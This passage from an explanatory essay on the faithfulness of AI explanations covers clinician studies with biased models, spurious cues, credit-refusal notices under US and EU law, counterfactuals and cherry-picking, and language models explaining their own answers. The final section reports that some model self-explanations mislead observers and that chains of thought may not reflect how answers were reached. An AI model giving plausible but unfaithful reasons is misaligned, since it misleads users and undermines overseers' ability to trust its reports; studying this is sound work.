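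Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, found much less disagreement. They trained 85 models on house prices and 85 on wine quality, and kept those whose squared error was within 15% of the best. With SHAP, the top feature differed between two models in 10% to 12% of comparisons. With LIME, it differed in 3% of comparisons for houses and almost never for wine. But every model that met the accuracy limit was built from trees, so the experiment left out the pairs that disagreed most in Thackshanaramana's study. It also compared only the top feature, so it would miss changes further down the ranking.

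When the explainer gave two models different top features, Spieker and colleagues checked whether each model responded more strongly than the other to its own top feature. With SHAP, this check failed in 76% of cases for houses and 66% for wine. They suggest that such disagreements often come from the explainer, not the models. However, they tested the models by shifting one feature by a fixed amount, and even correct SHAP values need not match the effect of such a shift.

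A developer who has trained several models can at least check how much their explanations vary. Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the rank correlations between the explanations of every pair of models that agree on a person's class. When the average over four models was above 0.7, a fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when it was below 0.5. The cut-offs and these percentages come from the same data sets, so the score may work less well on other data.

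The heart-attack model also has this problem. Bin Tareaf and colleagues refitted it to the 2023 survey and got curves within the uncertainty bands of the 2022 ones, which is good evidence that its explanations are stable from year to year. But the logistic regression was only 0.0025 less accurate and is just as readable, and its explanation for the same respondent could be different yet equally faithful to its own calculation.

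## Clinicians shown explanations of a biased model

A doctor who sees a model's prediction on a hospital ward has only the explanation, the patient's records and their own training to go on, whereas Bin Tareaf and colleagues could check explanations against a model whose workings they knew. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), a randomised study published in *JAMA*, tested whether heatmaps help clinicians notice that a model is systematically wrong. US regulators had asked for explanations partly for this purpose. Guidance from the Food and Drug Administration calls for models whose logic clinicians can review, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

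### Nine patients with respiratory failure

In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took an online survey. They were each asked to read nine vignettes, short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure that included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were each to be a cause.

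They had no model for the first two vignettes. For the next six, a model scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100, and in three of these six its scores were biased. The trial's registration, reproduced in trials.co's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three biases, of which each clinician saw one:

- a high score for pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older
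- a high score for heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more
- a high score for COPD if the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray

The scores for the other two diagnoses came from the standard model. Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations as well as scores, and 231 to see scores alone. The explanations were Grad-CAM heatmaps laid over the X-ray, and they appeared only when a score was above 50.

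| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% (68.3% to 77.8%) | |
| Standard model, scores only | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model, scores only | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model clearly made clinicians less accurate. Adding heatmaps to its predictions raised their accuracy by 2.3 points, but the 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps may have lowered accuracy slightly, or restored nearly two-thirds of what was lost. With the standard model, heatmaps added 1.5 points, which could also easily be due to chance.

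The harm to the affected diagnosis was probably larger than the table suggests, because accuracy was measured across all three assessments clinicians made per patient, and the bias affected only one. If the other two were as accurate as at baseline, accuracy on the affected diagnosis fell by about 34 percentage points. The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss was in specificity, so clinicians more often diagnosed a condition the patient did not have. This is consistent with the study's design, in which every bias produced high scores.

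### A heatmap that pointed at bone

To create the age bias, the researchers trained a network to predict patients' ages from X-rays and presented it to clinicians as a predictor of pneumonia. The University of Michigan article shows one of the model's heatmaps, which highlights bone outside the lungs. Bone density is a clue to age but not to pneumonia. The patient did not have pneumonia, yet some clinicians diagnosed it. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered such explanations obvious and had expected clinicians to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly.

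An explanation can mislead because it is unfaithful, as when a heatmap looks the same for a trained network and a random one. Even a faithful explanation can fail if the reader draws the wrong conclusion from it or ignores it. The bone heatmap seems to have failed in the second way, since it highlighted the kind of tissue that a network trained to predict age would use. A more faithful method would probably have highlighted bone too, and clinicians would have had the same difficulty.

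A heatmap shows which areas of an image influenced the network's score, but not what the network detected there. A clinician had to infer from a bright patch over a collarbone that the network might be estimating age, and then discount the score. It would have been more direct to tell clinicians that "this model gives a high pneumonia score to every patient aged 80 or over". But this is a global explanation, and somebody has to discover the bias before they can write it.

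Many of the clinicians also had little reason to look for a fault, since 66.7% did not know that AI could be systematically biased with respect to patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. The accuracy figures do not distinguish clinicians who misread the heatmaps from those who ignored them.

Clinicians can also misuse a faithful explanation. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that they may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause, as a hospital might have done with the model that assigned a lower risk of death to pneumonia patients with asthma.

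Researchers can isolate the effect of unfaithful explanations by keeping the model's recommendation and replacing only the explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this in ten cases. Without telling the clinicians, the researchers shuffled the contributions among the features, so the stated reasons for each insulin dose were false. Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the design avoids the ambiguity of changing the model and its explanation together.

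### What the survey cannot show about a hospital

Nobody treated a patient on the basis of these answers, so the study measured diagnostic accuracy but not harm. The effect on a real ward could be larger or smaller. According to an editorial quoted by AuntMinnie, time pressure would probably make clinicians defer to a model more. But on a ward they can order another test, ask a radiologist or watch how the patient responds to treatment.

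Participants also saw only six predictions, which gave them little chance to notice patterns in the model's predictions. Someone who used the same tool for months might notice that it diagnosed pneumonia in nearly every patient over 80, or might stop checking it altogether. The participants were younger than average and were the clinicians who make treatment decisions. Imaging specialists might have understood the heatmaps better.

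The comparison with baseline is slightly weaker than the comparison between the two groups, because every clinician saw the vignettes without a model first, and some of the change from baseline could come from practice or fatigue. This doesn't affect the estimate of what heatmaps added, because both groups followed the same order. The study also tested only one kind of explanation, so it provides little evidence about lists of features or written reasons.

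### A planted cue that the user does not suspect

In the *JAMA* study, the misleading information was at least visible in the images the heatmaps marked, because the X-rays showed signs of the patient's age. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a harder situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to rely on a *spurious cue*, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with the task. The cue was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and the tasks used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs.

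They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85% of them into the class associated with that cue, and as normal if no cue moved more than 10%. They then tested four heatmap methods, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses, and a method that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction.

When the researchers knew the cue and explained images that contained it, the heatmap and concept methods could detect the tag and the stripes but did less well with the blur. A user who doesn't know the cue may inspect only ordinary images, which lack it. A faithful heatmap of an X-ray without a hospital tag cannot highlight the tag, even if the network would rely on one whenever it appeared. More faithful local explanations would not solve this problem, because the user is explaining the wrong inputs. Adebayo and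 colleagues found that explanations of ordinary images did not reliably distinguish faulty networks from normal ones.

Heatmaps also failed on faithfulness by giving false alarms, suggesting that a normal network relied on a cue when it did not. The measurements used SSIM, the similarity score that Binder and colleagues criticised for rewarding noise, so the exact values for different heatmap methods deserve some caution.

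In a separate study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, saw predictions from a dog-breed classifier with one of three kinds of explanation or none. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use. One group had been warned that it might rely on spurious cues. No explanation helped people detect this fault without the warning. Among those who were warned, only the concept-based explanation helped, and only when the cues were visible.

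The wolf and husky experiment had a more encouraging result, but snow is an easy cue to suspect. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the pessimistic conclusion, arguing that some explainers may be effective at detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a way to score any type of explainer on this task. But a busy person may not notice a fault even if the explanation contains enough information to reveal it.

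Explanations have exposed faults in models when someone was looking for them. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model predicting deaths in intensive care in which a priest's visit was a strong predictor. A clinician can recognise the problem from the feature's name, because a priest often comes when staff already expect the patient to die. A patch of bone or a slight blur is much harder to interpret.

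### Accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones

An explanation may persuade people to accept both correct and wrong AI answers, and overall accuracy can hide these two effects. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how often university students agreed with correct AI answers and how often they recovered from wrong ones by choosing the right answer instead.

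In a first experiment, 27 people worked on visual puzzles in which they chose the missing panel of a pattern. They answered 37.0% correctly alone, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when they saw the explanation.

Cohen and colleagues then ran two experiments in which different groups of 20 people saw different kinds of support. One used the visual puzzles and the other logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. In both, they chose ten hard questions so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

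| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Explanation written by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% |
| LSAT questions | Explanation written by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| LSAT questions | Explanation written by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% |
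| LSAT questions | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| LSAT questions | Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% |

On the puzzles, participants took 13 of 80 chances to correct an error when shown fluent explanations and 30 of 80 when shown probabilities. The test across all four kinds of support fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). The explanations and their accompanying answers also came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities and their answers came from a specialised network, so some of the difference may reflect how convincing each system's wrong answers were.

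On the LSAT questions, by contrast, people who saw the language model's explanations answered 72.5% correctly, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers. They also corrected more of the AI's errors, though still fewer than half. The paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy and error correction, so one may be a copying mistake, but the advantage in accuracy is large.

Readers can check an argument about an LSAT question against the question, but to check a verbal account of a visual puzzle they have to translate it back into shapes. The probabilities were also less useful on the LSAT because the model often gave wrong answers a very high probability. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they changed the task, the model and the explanations together, so they cannot tell which change mattered. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI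 help, offers some evidence that checking matters. Explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between answers by 12%.

In medicine, an explanation can raise confidence without making diagnoses more accurate. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI support raised clinicians' average accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations increased their trust and confidence but did not significantly improve accuracy further (p = 0.34).

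### How many papers test explanations on people

Few papers on explainable AI include experiments like these. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 had phrases in their titles or abstracts that suggested an evaluation with people. They read these 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested their method on people.

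The true share is probably higher. The search used phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", one of the most common names for this kind of test. It would also have missed the *JAMA* abstract, which refers to "explanations" and "clinicians". Suh and colleagues argue that even if the true share were ten times their figure, it would be only 7%. But they also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, of which one in five included an evaluation with users.

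The findings from the 253 papers don't depend on this estimate. Of the 237 on topic, 109 had no human evaluation. Of the other 128, 13 didn't report how many people took part, and some used only two or three experts. Many asked participants whether they found the method explainable, which measures plausibility and cannot show whether they would catch a model's mistake.

### The medical defence of post-hoc explanations

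Oh defended post-hoc methods only for scientific discovery. In *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) defend their use in patient care. They argue that these explanations can help clinicians predict how a model behaves, diagnose more accurately and justify their decisions, even though they only approximate the model's reasoning. Critics call them "fool's gold" for that reason. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring reply that we rely on human experts' explanations even though these also often fail to match the process that produced the experts' judgements.

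Their main evidence on accuracy is a study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately with heatmaps than with a black box's output alone. The radiologists were also more likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. The melanoma study found no significant gain, and the *JAMA* study found a small, uncertain gain with the standard model. These results support the modest claim that explanations sometimes help clinicians who use a reasonably good model.

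The evidence gives much less support to using explanations as protection against a bad model. A specialist may notice a good model's occasional mistakes, but a biased model can be wrong in the same way about a whole group of patients. The *JAMA* study found that explanations gave no significant protection, even though its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray. Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations may not reliably reveal spurious correlations and reject the idea that any single method can solve the black-box problem.

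Their claim about justification is harder to defend when a clinician cannot tell whether a heatmap is faithful. A bright patch over bone should count against the score if the heatmap is faithful, but a bright patch over the lungs is no good reason to accept the score if the heatmap is unfaithful. Hatherley and colleagues suggest combining explanations with information about a system's design, training data and known failures. A warning that a pneumonia model had performed badly in patients over 80 would address the age bias more directly than a heatmap, but the developer would have to test the model on those patients before a hospital used it.

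## The reasons given for refusing credit

A refused borrower usually has only the reasons that the lender supplies, whereas a clinician who doubts a model's explanation can still examine the patient. Both US and EU law give borrowers a right to some explanation. US rules let lenders choose the method for producing it, and that choice can change which reasons the borrower receives.

### What a US lender must disclose

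The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rules that implement it (Regulation B) require lenders to give refused applicants the specific, principal reasons for the refusal or tell them that they can ask for those reasons. A lender can't meet this requirement by saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the official interpretation of these rules. Under its *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender must disclose every principal reason, even one with no clear connection to creditworthiness, such as the age of the applicant's car. But the notice need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers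 more than four unlikely to help.

The applicant with an income of 24 and a debt of 3 could therefore receive a notice that gives only "income" as the reason. This would be true, but the applicant would not learn from it that an income of 25 would have been enough.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) explain in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that Congress had two purposes in requiring these notices. Lenders who have to state their reasons should be less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can improve their finances or correct errors in their records, but an unfaithful reason serves neither purpose.

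The CFPB gives two examples of acceptable ways to select reasons for a model that adds up points. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. These can produce different answers, as in this invented case:

| | Income | Payment history |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 10 | 12 |
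| Average for people who only just passed | 20 | 18 |
| Average for all applicants | 15 | 21 |

Compared with people who only just passed, the applicant is 10 points short on income and 6 short on payment history. Compared with all applicants, they are 5 short on income and 9 short on payment history. A lender that gives only one reason could name either factor.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that lenders owe applicants specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. A footnote adds that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must still be able to validate them. The CFPB withdrew the circular and 66 other guidance documents in May 2025, though the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final.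 The duty to give reasons remains because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. Shanklin and colleagues add that a 2026 rule removed Regulation B's test for discriminatory effects but kept the notification requirements.

### A bank's procedure for choosing the reasons

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to find the principal reasons when a lender uses a machine-learning model. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, start from a model that predicts the log odds of default. The bank later applied for a patent on the procedure, which has four steps:

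1. Choose a reference, which is a set of values that the model would approve.
2. Subtract the reference's log odds of default from the refused applicant's.
3. Divide the difference among the factors using Baseline Shapley values.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

Baseline Shapley values replace a "missing" feature with the value from a single reference, whereas SHAP averages over a background data set. For two factors, the first one's share is

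E₁ = ½[f(d₁, d₂) − f(a₁, d₂)] + ½[f(d₁, a₂) − f(a₁, a₂)]

where d₁ and d₂ are the refused applicant's values and a₁ and a₂ are the reference's. This takes four queries. Ten factors need 1,024.

The reference can determine the result. Consider the applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 6, whom the lender's rule refuses. If we code refusal as 1 and approval as 0, the shares are:

| Approved reference | Income's share | Debt's share |
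|---|---|---|
| Income 30, debt 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Income 40, debt 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Income 60, debt 0 | ½ | ½ |

The shares add up to 1 in every row, as they should, but a notice with one reason would give debt as the reason in the first case and income in the second. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) makes this point about Baseline Shapley values in general. A correct total shows that the shares account for the chosen comparison, but not that the lender chose an appropriate one.

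Nair and colleagues leave the choice of reference open, mentioning very high values of every predictor, a percentile such as the median, and the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant. Shanklin and colleagues report that the bank's illustration used the 75th percentile of each predictor. They argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, because a notice should explain why the applicant fell short of approval, not why they differ from an excellent borrower. The CFPB's example of people who only just passed supports their argument. But the first two references in the table are both as close to the threshold as the rule allows, and they give opposite reasons, so a lender would also need a criterion for choosing between them.

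The lender also has to decide which features to group into one factor. Suppose the log odds rise by 1 only if three features are all unfavourable, and the reference is favourable on all three. If the lender treats the features separately, each gets a third of the rise. If it combines the first two into one factor, that factor gets a half, which is less than the two-thirds they get separately. A broad factor may also be too vague to help. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* gives the example of a large share for revolving credit, which could reflect a high balance or a low limit.

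### The notion of faithfulness behind the procedure

Shanklin and colleagues worked out which test of faithfulness would always prefer the notice that this procedure selects. Suppose a notice N names k of the m factors. The test picks a group of factors D at random, replaces the applicant's values for those factors with the reference's, and records how far the log odds of default fall. It then checks whether the fall tends to be larger when D includes more of the factors in the notice:

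faithfulness of N = Corr(fall in log odds for D, share of N's factors that are in D)

The probability of picking each group follows the same pattern as KernelSHAP's weights. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, among notices of equal length, this correlation ranks notices in the same order as the average Baseline Shapley value of their named factors. The procedure therefore assumes that a notice is most faithful when its factors account for the largest shares of the difference between the applicant and the reference.

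They give an example in which this assumption conflicts with the purpose of helping applicants. A short credit history and high utilisation (borrowing close to one's credit limit) add 4 to an applicant's log odds, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. Credit history and utilisation each get half of the 4, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the utilisation alone would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the utilisation figure was wrong in the applicant's record, the notice would give them no reason to check it.

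We can extend the example by scoring three possible notices in several ways:

| Factors named | Average share | Correlation | Average fall if one named factor changes | Fall if both change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | 2.75 | 0.69 | 2.75 | 5.5 |
| Credit history, late payments | 2.5 | 0.60 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Credit history, utilisation | 2 | 0.43 | 4 | 4 |

The bank's notice scores best on the first two measures, the notice that names the two interacting factors scores best on the third, and the mixed notice scores best on the last, a form of erasure test. All the numbers are exact, so better estimates would not settle which notice is most faithful. That depends on whether a "principal reason" is a factor that accounts for a large share of the difference, one that would help if changed alone, or one that would help if changed together with others.

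The difference could matter to an applicant whose log odds were 3.5 above the limit. Correcting the utilisation alone would secure the loan, but correcting either the late payments or the inquiries alone would not.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone also has a flaw. Suppose a model adds a penalty if either of two factors is unfavourable, and both are. Changing one leaves the penalty in place, so this method would attribute the penalty to neither factor. Shanklin and colleagues therefore do not propose a replacement. They conclude that a lender using the bank's procedure has to justify using shares to choose which reasons the applicant sees, since Regulation B doesn't settle the question.

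### The right to an explanation in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile-phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment.

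The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it has to show the information to the data-protection authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. A one-word reason such as "income", which can satisfy Regulation B, would probably not meet this standard.

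Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. A later amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, but Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so the postponement may not cover it.

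### The nearest application that the model would approve

Telling someone how different data would have changed a decision amounts to giving a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2018), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, look for the changed input x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the original input, f(x′) is the model's output for the changed input and y′ is the output that the person wants. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises large changes. Increasing λ makes hitting the target more important. For d, they add up the absolute changes after dividing each by the feature's median absolute deviation (a measure of its typical spread), so that a change of one year and a change of one dollar don't count equally.

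For example, suppose a model's score is income divided by 50, the target is 0.5, income has a typical spread of 10, and the applicant earns 24. With λ = 100, the best x′ is still 24, because the penalty for changing income outweighs the gain from getting closer to the target. With λ = 1,250, the best x′ is 24.9, and it approaches 25 as λ increases.

Counterfactuals suit a refused applicant because they show what to change and by how much. SHAP values show neither, since their signs can be wrong as a guide to the effect of small changes. The lender can provide a counterfactual without revealing the rest of the model, and anyone with query access can check it with a single query.

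A counterfactual might still not satisfy US law. "You would have been approved with a debt of 5" is true for the applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 6, but it doesn't mention income, which a lender might have to disclose as another principal reason.

### Ties and impossible changes

The same applicant could also get the loan by raising their income to 40. If the typical spread is 10 for income and 1 for debt, both changes have a distance of 1. The objective therefore ranks them equally, though one may be much easier for this person.

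Different definitions of "nearest" can also lead to very different advice. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a 25-year-old applicant with an income of €25,000. The model would approve them if they earned €40,000 more and were 10 years older, or if they were 45 years older with the same income. The second option is better by *sparsity*, which counts how many features change, because only age changes. It is accurate, but the applicant would have to wait until they were 70 to follow it.

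Nair and colleagues suggest searching only among the features that an applicant can change. This would produce more practical advice, but it could hide discrimination. A search that leaves out gender cannot reveal that a woman would have got the loan if she were a man. An applicant who wants to know what to do next therefore needs a different counterfactual from one who wants to know whether the lender treated them fairly.

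### Approvals that no data support

A model can also approve an application for no good reason. Suppose a random forest follows the lender's rule, except that it accidentally approves incomes from 23 to 23.5, a range with no borrowers in its training data. The nearest approved income for the applicant earning 24 would then be 23.5, so the counterfactual explanation would be that they would have been approved if they had earned less.

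Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call such a counterfactual *unjustified*. A counterfactual is *justified* if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same class, and the model's prediction stays the same along the whole path. In the credit example, every path from 23.5 to a borrower who repaid passes through incomes that the forest classifies as refusals.

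To test for this problem, Laugel and colleagues started from an input and found the nearest training example that the model correctly put in the other class. They sampled many points within that distance and linked neighbouring points that the model put in that class. If a group of linked points did not connect to any correctly classified training example, even after a wider search, they counted its points as unjustified. The method only approximates a continuous path, so with too few samples it can miss small pockets or link points across a gap.

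They then looked at inputs where more than 25% of the possible counterfactuals were unjustified and checked how often three existing methods returned a justified one.

| Data and model | Inputs with any unjustified counterfactuals nearby | Average share unjustified | Justified answers for the riskiest inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, random forest | 41% | 0.05% | 63% to 70% |
| Half-moons (artificial), random forest | 37% | 7.0% | 67% to 83% |
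| Boston house prices, random forest | 63% | 16.0% | 84% to 100% |
| Boston house prices, support vector classifier | 29% | 6.1% | 93% to 100% |
| ProPublica's recidivism data, random forest | 81% | 26.6% | 94% to 98% |

The 81% figure measures only whether an unjustified counterfactual exists nearby. Even for the riskiest inputs in the recidivism data, the methods returned one at most 6% of the time. At a large lender, the same rate would still affect many people. Of the three methods, LORE, which tries to change few features, did best or tied for best on every data set. Laugel and colleagues suggest that methods can avoid these pockets by accepting counterfactuals somewhat farther from the input. Logistic regression has no unjustified counterfactuals, because each side of its straight boundary is a single connected region.

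An unjustified counterfactual is still faithful, because the model would approve that application. But it is poor advice, because the approval depends on an accident of training. If the lender retrained the forest, the pocket at 23.5 could disappear before the applicant reapplied.

### When explainers disagree about one model

Lenders can also get different reasons from different explanation methods. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2024) interviewed data scientists about such differences and compared popular post-hoc methods on the same predictions. The explanations often differed, and practitioners tended to choose between them by rules of thumb, such as favouring a particular method.

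One of their measures is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. In the credit example with interacting factors, late payments and inquiries have the two largest Shapley shares, while credit history and utilisation have the two largest effects when changed alone. These pairs don't overlap, so the agreement for the top two features is 0, although both methods describe the model correctly. Disagreement is therefore weak evidence that either explanation is wrong, but it does show that a practitioner who picks a method by habit is also choosing, perhaps unknowingly, which question to answer for the applicant.

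Shanklin and colleagues show that tests of faithfulness can disagree in the same way. They built a model with four features and three explanations of one prediction. The first explanation best predicted the effect of changing single features. The second selected the two features that best preserved the model's score on their own, and the third selected the two whose removal lowered it most. A lender could pick any of the three and cite a published measure of faithfulness to support it.

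### Choosing the convenient answer

When several counterfactuals are true, a lender can mislead an applicant by disclosing only the one that suits it. Hinns and colleagues describe a fictional lender, Bob, who tells a refused applicant, Alice, that she would have got the loan if she had earned more and worked for two more years. She would also have got it if she had been a man. Bob had said he preferred explanations with fewer changes, so by his own standard he should have given her the explanation about her sex.

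Hinns and colleagues call an explanation *cherry-picked* if it isn't the highest-ranked one under the provider's true procedure, which includes the model, the method for generating counterfactuals and the ranking rule. The definition doesn't mention intent, so it would also cover an honest mistake.

A provider can disguise cherry-picking by choosing the ranking rule after seeing the candidates. In another of their examples, the applicant is a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job. Two of the candidates are:

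| Counterfactual | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income €28,000, male | 2 | 1.044 |
| Income €26,000, permanent job, aged 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

A provider that counts changes will choose the first explanation, and one that measures distance after rescaling the features will choose the second. Both rules are common, so a provider that wants to hide the role of gender can say it uses distance, and the second explanation will pass an auditor's check.

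Hinns and colleagues used census data, a random forest and a program called DiCE to test how much an auditor could detect. In the version they used, DiCE replaces randomly chosen features with values from other people in the data, starting with one feature and adding more until the decision changes. The simulated provider secretly rejected explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status.

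When the auditor had the full code and the provider claimed to minimise distance, rerunning the procedure exposed the cherry-picking within ten cases. When the provider claimed to minimise the number of changes, many explanations tied, so the first ten cases did not expose it, but eight of the first 100 did.

Detection became much harder without the random seeds. Hinns and colleagues made 100 pairs of runs, varying the seed of either the forest or DiCE. In each pair, one run could change any feature, while the other could not change the sensitive ones. An auditor could not reliably detect this restriction by looking for worse explanations. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the restricted run needed fewer changes on average, apparently because the restriction steered DiCE away from unhelpful features.

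These experiments cover standard measures of quality, such as distance and sparsity. An auditor could also count how often sex appears in the explanations. If it appears regularly in unrestricted runs but never in the provider's explanations, that would be suspicious, though the provider could reply that it leaves out everything people cannot change. An auditor who can query the model can test it more directly by changing only the applicant's recorded sex and checking whether the decision changes. This test would not detect reliance on features that stand in for sex, but it doesn't depend on which explanations the provider chose to disclose.

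Applicants can do very little with only their explanations, even if they pool them. Hinns and colleagues describe one exception. Suppose a lender claims to use a linear model, but in its explanations it tells women to earn more than €50,000 and men to earn less. No linear model of income and gender can produce both answers, so the lender's claim must be false.

People who control a model can also deliberately mislead explanation methods that work by querying it, including LIME and SHAP.

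Even an auditor who reproduces every explanation cannot rule out that the provider tried other seeds or rules without disclosing them. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the provider's choices in advance. Providers would commit to their seeds, computing budget and ranking rule before generating any explanations, and regulators would agree on standard procedures for fields such as banking. Regulators would also have to decide whether the search may change features such as gender.

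## Language models explaining their own answers

Anyone can ask a language model why it gave an answer and get a reply in ordinary prose, whereas a lender has to work out the reasons for a refusal from its model's inputs, outputs or internals. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested such replies from 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Every model's explanations helped observers predict how that model would answer similar questions. But 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, misled every observer. A fluent explanation can also persuade people to accept a wrong answer.

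### Reasons given after the answer and before it

When a user asks a language model to explain an answer it has already given, the explanation is post-hoc and local. The user needs only text access, so the same request works on any model that can hold a conversation, but not on other models such as decision trees. The model generates the explanation in a further run, with the answer now included in its input, so it can give a reason that fits the answer even if that reason played no part in producing it.

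A *chain of thought* is text that a model writes before its answer. It is local but not strictly post-hoc, because the model generates the answer from both the question and the chain of thought. This makes it close to a built-in explanation that can be read without access to the model's internals. But the computation that produces each word stays hidden, and the answer may not depend on the written text. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them. The effect on the answers varied substantially between tasks. Where such changes have no effect, the chain of thought is no better evidence of how the model reached its answer than a reason requested afterwards.

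*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking a model for an explanation can also change its decision. A model asked for an answer and a reason in one request may explain an answer it would not have given if asked for the answer alone.

### Predicting the answer to a similar question

Mayne and colleagues made questions from rows of data, such as whether a patient with a certain profile has heart disease. A second model, the predictor, saw a question and the first model's answer. It then predicted the first model's answer for another real patient who differed in at most two features, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven data sets, averaged the results over five predictors and calculated

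gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9/30, or 30%. The gains for the 18 models ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even if a different model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer.

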